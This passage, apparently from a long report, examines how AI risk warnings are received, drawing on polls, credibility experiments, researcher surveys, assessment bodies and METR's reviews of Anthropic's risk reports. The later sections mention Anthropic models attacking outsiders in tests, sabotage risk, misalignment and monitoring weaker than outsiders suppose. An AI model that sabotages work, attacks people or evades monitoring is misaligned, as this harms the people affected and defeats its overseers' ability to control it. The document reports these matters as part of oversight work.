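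The American and Chinese governments had access to the same warnings. Bengio's international report drew on experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's talks in Washington began, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council, where both countries have permanent seats. Chinese Communist Party writers cite Hinton and Musk by name.

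Those experts are much harder to connect to the leaders' decisions. The published accounts of the two meetings attribute no proposal to any scientist. Trump had publicly rejected the warnings, and Xi's phrase about human control was three years old. The incident channel could be a response to Hinton's fears, or simply to the July attacks and ordinary worries about cyberwar.

Xi's government may fear a loss of control, want relief from chip restrictions, hope to lead developing countries or want to protect the Party, and the same speech would serve all of these aims. Trump may take the danger more seriously than he admits, or may want an agreement to announce. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action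 together".

A government's decision to give up something it values would be better evidence than its speeches. Beijing would make such a decision if it stopped a Chinese company from training a self-improving model, as would Washington if it accepted inspections of American laboratories.

This matters for the race argument, which depends on what China would do. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, but cannot unless China does, and China won't. He found that many people in the AI industry say confidently that China won't slow down just after admitting that they are not experts on China. Qing Yuan's essay is some evidence against that claim, since a Party journal now describes the danger in terms close to Hinton's, but the evidence is weak because the same journal wants development to continue. The agreements announced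 in September and November did not limit how fast either country could develop AI, so they did not test whether China would slow down if the United States offered to do the same.

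## What surveys and experiments show about experts' credibility

People who warn about AI have campaigned for particular laws, and their opponents have accused them of marketing, conspiracy and regulatory capture. Both the campaigning and the accusations could reduce public trust in the people giving the warnings, and experiments can test whether they do. Opinion polls reach more people and can track changes in their views, but seldom show why those changes happen.

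### Scientists who recommend policies

In summer 2014 John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a climate scientist they had invented, and one post from his Facebook page. Each participant read one of six posts. In the mildest, Wilson only described a recent finding. In others he explained the dangers of climate change, compared several policies or urged people to act, and in two he recommended a specific policy. A member of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

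Participants found Wilson about equally credible in five of the six versions. He lost credibility when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, but not when he recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* quotes the team's conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate without harming themselves or their field.

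This was a gentle test because nobody attacked Wilson and participants judged him straight after reading one post. Even the mildest post was about climate change, so people who distrust all climate scientists may have rated him poorly whatever he wrote. The experiment therefore measured any further credibility he lost by recommending a policy, but not any he lost by raising the subject.

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tried the same approach with flu, marijuana and severe weather as well as climate change. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The effect depended largely on whether participants thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Accusations about motive, which are common in arguments over AI, therefore target something people consider when judging a scientist's credibility.

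### A journal that endorsed a candidate

*Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 presidential election. Floyd Zhang (2023) tested the endorsement's effects in a preregistered experiment, recording the hypotheses and analysis methods in advance. About 2,000 voters read about the endorsement and about 2,000 did not, according to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023).

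Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't. They were also much less likely to ask for *Nature* articles on COVID-19 vaccines when Zhang offered them, so the loss of trust affected their behavior as well as their survey answers. Their trust in scientists in general fell too. Biden supporters trusted *Nature* and scientists slightly more, but most of these increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

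*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature"*, by Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, reports a large fall in trust in *Nature* and a considerably smaller fall in trust in American scientists. A reproduction re-examines the original data, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other people or another journal. Many participants had probably never read *Nature*, and the endorsement may have been most of what they knew about it, so a scientist with a long public record might lose less trust.

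*Nature*'s editors replied in March 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it. They may think some elections matter enough to justify losing some readers' trust. But Zhang's results suggest that their endorsement lost trust without winning votes.

### Recommending a policy and backing a party

The two experiments are easiest to reconcile if scientists lose less trust by recommending a policy than by choosing between parties. A Republican can dislike a limit on carbon dioxide without concluding that Wilson is a political opponent, but a Trump supporter will have little doubt that *Nature* is one after it endorses Biden.

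Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Politicized Scientists*. They asked Americans to rate invented profiles of academics who had posted political opinions of varying strength. Participants found politically neutral academics the most credible. The more strongly an academic leaned towards either party, the less credible participants found both the academic and the research.

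But Kotcher's experiment also differed from Zhang's in that it concerned one man, Wilson, rather than an institution, *Nature*. It also took place before Trump's first campaign and before the pandemic, which made scientific advice much more partisan. Zhang also measured each candidate's supporters separately. An average over all participants can hide a loss of trust in one group if trust rises in another.

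Most people do not object to scientists' advocacy in principle. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed almost 72,000 people. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. About half of the participants (52%) wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought scientists should not advocate specific policies. People on the political right trusted scientists less in the United States and much of Europe, but political orientation made little difference in most countries. The survey asked about scientists in general, so people who approved of advocacy may have had in mind scientists who agree with them.

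Most prominent AI researchers have so far taken positions on issues rather than endorsed candidates. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton's support for California's safety bill was closer to Wilson's advocacy than to *Nature*'s endorsement. A researcher who endorsed a candidate for Congress would be taking a greater risk. Politicians can also link a researcher to their party by using the researcher's warning to attack the other party.

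### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The distraction thesis holds, in part, that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

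Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants were already much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Sympathy for the warnings is unlikely to explain this result, since Hoes referred to the fear of extinction as "sci-fi doom" in an announcement reproduced in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The post treats the distraction thesis as refuted, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support.

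Critics such as Timnit Gebru and *Nature*'s editors were mainly concerned about governments and newspapers. A voter can worry about both superintelligence and housing discrimination, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of months of news dominated by one subject. They are strong evidence against the claim about individual readers but weak evidence about institutions.

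Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about existential risk did the least to make people want to act, and messages about jobs and children did the most. The researchers had reason to want an accurate result because they hoped to use whichever message worked. However, they ran the test almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and a message that failed in 2025 might work better after a real attack by AI agents.

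A longer argument can have a much larger effect than a headline, at least on people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a March 2026 discussion at Harvard of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among 89 attendees, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards.

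Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The event had no comparison group, and the attendees answered while the speakers' arguments were still fresh. The difference between the two groups is still relevant because most voters know little about the subject.

### Who gives the warning

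No published experiment appears to have attributed the same warning of AI catastrophe to a professor, a company head, a former employee and a politician, then compared how far people believe each one. No one seems to have tested the effect of telling readers that the speaker would profit, either. It is therefore unknown whether Coxon's resignation made him more believable than Dario Amodei, or whether Anthropic's stock listing made Amodei less believable.

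The nearest attempt is Meijuan Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), an experiment conducted in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults. Each participant saw an invented post from the social network Weibo about a danger of AI, attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds, and rated its credibility and their trust in AI and in science. Zhang has released the raw data without an analysis. Only about 106 people saw the post from each source, enough to detect large differences between sources but not small ones.

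In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the source of a message, but on the much less frightening subject of AI's effect on the environment. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message, a message that AI saves energy, or a message that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

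The content of the message had a large effect, with favourable messages raising the rating by about 20 points and unfavourable ones lowering it by about 29. The source made little difference. An unfavourable message lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, only participants' interest in an AI-enabled refrigerator differed noticeably between the two sources.

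In this experiment, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both messages rested on the same authority, and neither source had anything to sell. The result therefore does not show that readers ignore who is speaking. The experiment did not test whether they respond differently to an AI company's chief executive, who has something to sell, than to a professor.

Experiments on subjects other than AI suggest that accusing experts of self-interest makes people less likely to believe their claims. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes and colleagues (2018) asked 439 students and 199 other adults to judge scientific claims. After each claim, participants read a criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Alleging a conflict of interest reduced belief in the claim about as much as criticizing the evidence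 or alleging fraud.

If people react to warnings about AI in the same way, David Sacks can weaken a warning from Anthropic without addressing its evidence. But nobody in Barnes's experiments answered the accusation, and participants did not know the claims from years of political argument. AI executives' interests are also less clear than those of a scientist paid by a drug company to praise its drug, because a warning can lose their companies business as well as win it.

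### American opinion before and after September 2026

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, after the extinction statement and months of publicity, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023).

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals (45% to 42%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%.

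Polls that divide people by party give a less consistent picture:

| Poll | Share who say that | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2026 | They are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | not given | 37% |
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% |
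| YouGov, 18 to 21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The first three rows come from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, YouGov (2026) and University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

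The 5-point difference over speed could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 6 points if each party had about 500 respondents. The 24-point difference in September is far too large to be chance. YouGov began that poll four days after Trump called the danger a hoax, which suggests, but does not establish, that he divided the parties within a week.

The table cannot support that inference, because the questions set different thresholds for concern. Someone who thinks AI is "somewhat" risky counts in the Wisconsin figure but would not call the risks "very serious". Democrats and Republicans could have agreed in July that AI was risky while already disagreeing about how risky. Only earlier answers to the September question could show how much of the September gap was new.

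On other questions the parties remained close after September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. People in both parties were worried. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Few thought either party would handle AI better, though 67% disapproved of how Trump had handled it.

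The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast did not visibly rise after the September warnings. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%. Excluding the 16% who chose Pew's "not sure" option, the February figure would be 75%, higher than the Associated Press figure in October. In May, one YouGov poll put it at 71%. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, so they were ready to believe what the researchers who resigned or spoke out were telling them.

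More people did express fear for humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes similar results from a *Politico* poll. The gap between YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure a 27-point rise, because YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, a much stronger claim than "could potentially threaten".

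The public also favored more cautious remedies than most politicians did. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing down than for stopping. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed development. When Gallup asked a similar question in spring 2025, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

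A partisan gap seems to be opening over how dangerous AI is, but not over whether the government should control it. The distinction matters for anyone who expects AI to follow climate change, where the parties divided over both the danger and the policy. Some division over AI policy existed early on. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials supported regulation less than Democratic ones in both 2022 and 2023, but by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported it too.

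The pattern also doesn't fit Merkley and Stecula's explanation of climate scepticism. If conservatives were rejecting the warning because Democrats endorsed it, their concern should have fallen, but it stayed at about 44%. Liberals may have become more worried because they distrust Trump and the technology executives who support him, because they oppose data centres, or because they noticed AI improving. Polls three years apart cannot separate these causes. In Britain, too, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people's political orientation was linked to how they judged the benefits and disadvantages of particular uses of AI.

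### Trust in AI companies as sources

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, who gave many of the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, and only 3% had a lot. A Pew survey earlier in the year, which the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* summarises, found that 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. It also found that 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and Democrats doubted the government's ability more than Republicans did.

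Nearly three-quarters feared that AI could threaten human survival, and a similar share distrusted the executives who said so. The two views are compatible. People who think an industry is reckless have good reason to fear what it builds. They may also believe an executive who admits to a danger but doubt the same executive's promise to manage it. Some may have paid more attention to Hinton and other scientists. Quinnipiac did not ask people whom they believed, so the poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

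The charge of self-interest does not seem to have persuaded most people to dismiss the danger. It may instead have shifted their fear from the machines to the people who own them. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents that act on their own.

### What AI researchers say

Campaigners have often cited *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. In October 2023, Grace's team questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conference proceedings. Among other things, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an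 outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

Critics objected to the survey's question and to the organisation that ran it, AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought the survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. The answers also depended on the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. These events are closely related, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have settled forecasts.

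In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did not ask respondents for probabilities because they think such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. They invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI and kept 4,260 complete responses. They sorted 3,718 replies to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories by hand.

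Malicious use was the most common worry, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, or about 126 people. In April 2026 a *Nature* article, *AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?*, used a figure of 3%, which matches this survey.

The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team categorized the replies. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories, and a reply that general AI "is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" counted under "safety". Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together account for at most 8.4%, since one reply could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, but about as large as the share who worried most about misinformation.

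Both surveys depend on who chose to reply, and only about 4% of the people O'Donovan's team invited were included in the results. Both teams also had views of their own. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The replies to O'Donovan's survey date from June and July 2024, although the paper came out in March 2026. Neither survey covers the major advances in AI since then, or the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

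### Why "top worry" and "probability" give such different figures

Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will spread serious misinformation. If asked for their greatest worry, 97 might name misinformation because it is almost certain, and three might name extinction because it would be worse. One newspaper could accurately report that only 3% of the researchers worry most about extinction, and another could just as accurately report that the typical researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5%.

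Neither figure can be worked out from the other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still worry about it more than anything else, while someone who puts it at 20% might worry more about a danger they expect next year or feel able to prevent. People's top worry reflects a mix of probability, severity, timing and whatever is in the news. Asking only about probability isolates one of these factors, but respondents may not have a number in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of such numbers as people "just giving you their gut feeling".

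Opponents of the warnings can misuse the first kind of answer by changing "worry most" to "worry". Karanam, of the survey team, came close to doing this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", although researchers who named another top worry may have been concerned about extinction too. When Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 78% agreed. That sample was small, and "catastrophic" covers much more than extinction. The 78% and the 3% come from different questions, so they don't contradict each other.

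People who campaign against AI can misuse the median estimate by presenting it as if scientists had measured a 5% risk. The median is the middle of a wide range of personal judgements, many of them from researchers who had never studied the question. In Field's survey, only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

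A single panel of experts can rank the same risks differently by concern and by severity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 areas of AI risk, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5%. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth when experts rated severity. Part of the difference arose because experts rated severity only in the areas they knew but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

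Voters' answers show the same split. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026). Jain's title, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, assumes that voters who gave only the first answer don't care, but some may have had a more urgent problem, such as rent, or seen nothing they could do about extinction.

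A list of researchers' top worries is more useful for finding out what they already see going wrong than for deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe. A government making that decision needs to know how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and the list doesn't measure either. O'Donovan and colleagues' result is a good reason to spend money on fighting fraud and misinformation, but it is not evidence that the chance of extinction is 3% or that it is negligible.

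## Ways of making warnings harder to misuse

A legislator who believes every expert warning about AI may still not know whether to vote for a disclosure law, a licensing requirement or a pause. The form of a warning greatly affects how much it helps with that decision.

| Form | Example | What a decision-maker can learn | What others have to fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement | The 2023 statement on extinction | That many experts take the danger seriously | Probability, timing and remedy |
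| Demand for a specific remedy | The March 2023 pause letter | What the signatories want, and later whether anyone did it | How far the remedy would reduce the risk, and at what cost |
| Resignation | Jacob Coxon's posts | What people inside a company believe, from someone who gave up money to say so | The evidence behind the belief, and usually the remedy |
| Company essay | Dario Amodei's essays | What a well-informed but interested party fears and proposes | Whatever the company left out |
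| Assessment report | The International AI Safety Report | The state of the evidence and where experts disagree | How to weigh the risks, and which policy to choose |

Each addition to a warning can reduce the number of people willing to sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, signed the one-sentence statement but not the pause letter. An assessment report has room for probabilities, evidence and dissent, but few ministers read hundreds of pages. Most rely on a summary, so whoever controls the summary has a lot of influence over how politicians use the report.

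### Setting out options instead of backing one

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compares expert advisers to people answering a visitor who asks where to eat. An "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as how far away the nearest Thai restaurant is. A "pure scientist" might explain the principles of nutrition. An "honest broker" hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose.

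Pielke considers advocacy legitimate, and Carl Sagan's call for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals is an example of it. Pielke objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts argue for a policy they prefer while claiming to report only what the science requires.

Experts acting as honest brokers on AI might describe a disclosure law, a licence, a negotiated slowdown, a national crash programme and no new policy, and estimate how each would affect the risk. A politician could still quote only the pages on the crash programme, but opponents could show what the same experts had written about a slowdown.

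The main objection is that choosing the options is itself political. Licences look extreme if they are the strictest option on a list that starts with voluntary tests, but moderate if the list also includes a ban on superintelligence. Experts also decide which consequences to count. They must choose which facts describe each option, too, if Daniel Sarewitz is right that each side can find sound facts to support what it wants. Pielke prefers to give the job to committees with varied members, but somebody still has to choose the members.

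Congress tried something close to this when it created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats sat on the office's board, and its staff set out policy options without recommending one. In 1984 the office published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles too remote to guide policy. The Pentagon's missile defence officials demanded that the office withdraw it. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995, saying it wanted to cut spending.

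The office lasted for two decades, which suggests that such a body can work. No one knows whether politicians misused its reports less than reports from other sources. Pielke's own experience is not very encouraging, since opponents of emission cuts often cite his research on storm losses even though he favours a carbon tax.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC makes it harder for governments to disown its findings on climate change by having them approve the summary. Scientists write the chapters, answer thousands of comments from reviewers and draft a Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then meet, usually for about a week, and must agree on every line of the summary. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the chapters, which the governments accept as a whole without editing. IPCC rules require neutrality on policy, so the scientists may describe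 what a carbon tax would do but may not recommend one.

Ministers will find it hard to dismiss a sentence as foreign propaganda if their own delegates approved it. But requiring that approval gives each government something close to a veto. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the text summarising one part of it. He suggested renaming the Summary for Policymakers the "Summary *by* Policymakers". The deleted findings remained in the full chapter, which far fewer people read.

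Diplomats use the approved text, but approval commits governments only loosely. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference in Poland "welcome" that report. Approval also didn't prevent misuse by supporters, since campaigners based the slogan "twelve years left" on the same report.

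### Two international assessments of AI

Since the Bletchley Park summit, Yoshua Bengio has led the scientific report now called the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Both follow the IPCC's rule against recommending policies, but neither uses its line-by-line approval process.

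| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Hundreds of scientists | About 100 experts | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity |
| What governments control | Every line of the summary | Nominees who comment on drafts; the writers decide | Appointment of the members |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years, plus special reports | About once a year, plus shorter updates | Once a year |

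The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, states disagreements openly. It says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more honest than claiming a consensus that doesn't exist, and more informative than António Guterres's use of the extinction statement. But the report does not estimate how many experts hold each view, so a politician can still quote whichever group is convenient.

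About 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition, which Britain, China and the European Union supported. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the UN panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

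These reports are less useful as a common starting point for negotiations without the support of the United States, where most frontier labs are based. But Bengio's team could publish without US consent. Under the IPCC's rules, an American delegation could have demanded deletions or blocked the summary altogether.

So far, only argument supports the claim that these assessments make warnings harder to misuse. One early case counts against it, because a Chinese commentator used the UN panel's findings to support an accusation against rival countries. The panel's rule against recommendations keeps it from endorsing a policy, but others can still add their own recommendations to its findings.

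### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Both AI assessments depend heavily on published research, but the companies hold much of the evidence about the newest models. The companies publish their own risk reports, but they also decide what goes into them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that at Anthropic "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents have also needed correction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company told Congress a faulty test setup best explained its models' attacks on outsiders, and later retreated from that explanation.

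METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, checks some of these reports using nonpublic information. In its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's claim that two of Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not catch a developer who tried to manipulate the review.

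In its later reviews, METR usually accepts Anthropic's conclusion but finds the evidence for it weaker than Anthropic suggests. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of the model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of such automation, supported the conclusion.

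Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", so critics can accept one claim and attack another. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

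In November METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster research.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version that METR saw gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but it was more reassuring than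 the private version because it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

METR also published its own estimate, and its main figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. An analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

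Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

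Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, admitted that the removal made METR's work harder to check and added that the details were commercially sensitive. Someone who wants AI to slow down should take the first reason seriously, since publishing a method for faster research would spread it. But secrecy also protects Anthropic from its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing text was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

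Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a way around this that he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper: Congress could subpoena the full report, so that elected officials could see the evidence without competitors getting it. The same article shows how quickly readers go beyond an assessment. Mowshowitz writes that "a naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, a forecast METR had not made.

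The reviews are the best evidence so far that an outside check can change a company's claims. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage, because the company had revised it and expected to publish the changes. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, so METR may not have caused the change. There is no comparable evidence that the reviews stop politicians from misusing the findings.

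### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has to agree to the terms on which METR does this work. For its September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. In October Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it did not remove anything. By November it could remove confidential material but could not hide that it had done so. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

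METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends on the companies for access, and has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises their redactions. Its staff and the companies' staff come from the same small profession. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

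Amodei's September proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would be more permanent. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. This would address a weakness in reviews of finished reports, which contain only what a company chooses to write down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described Anthropic's own promise of access as permanent, but the promise is voluntary and no law prevents the company from withdrawing it.

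In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself at all, particularly when the company offering a plan is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had partly anticipated this objection in a legislative proposal in June. Under the proposal, The Decoder reports, large developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop them from shopping for the most lenient one. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

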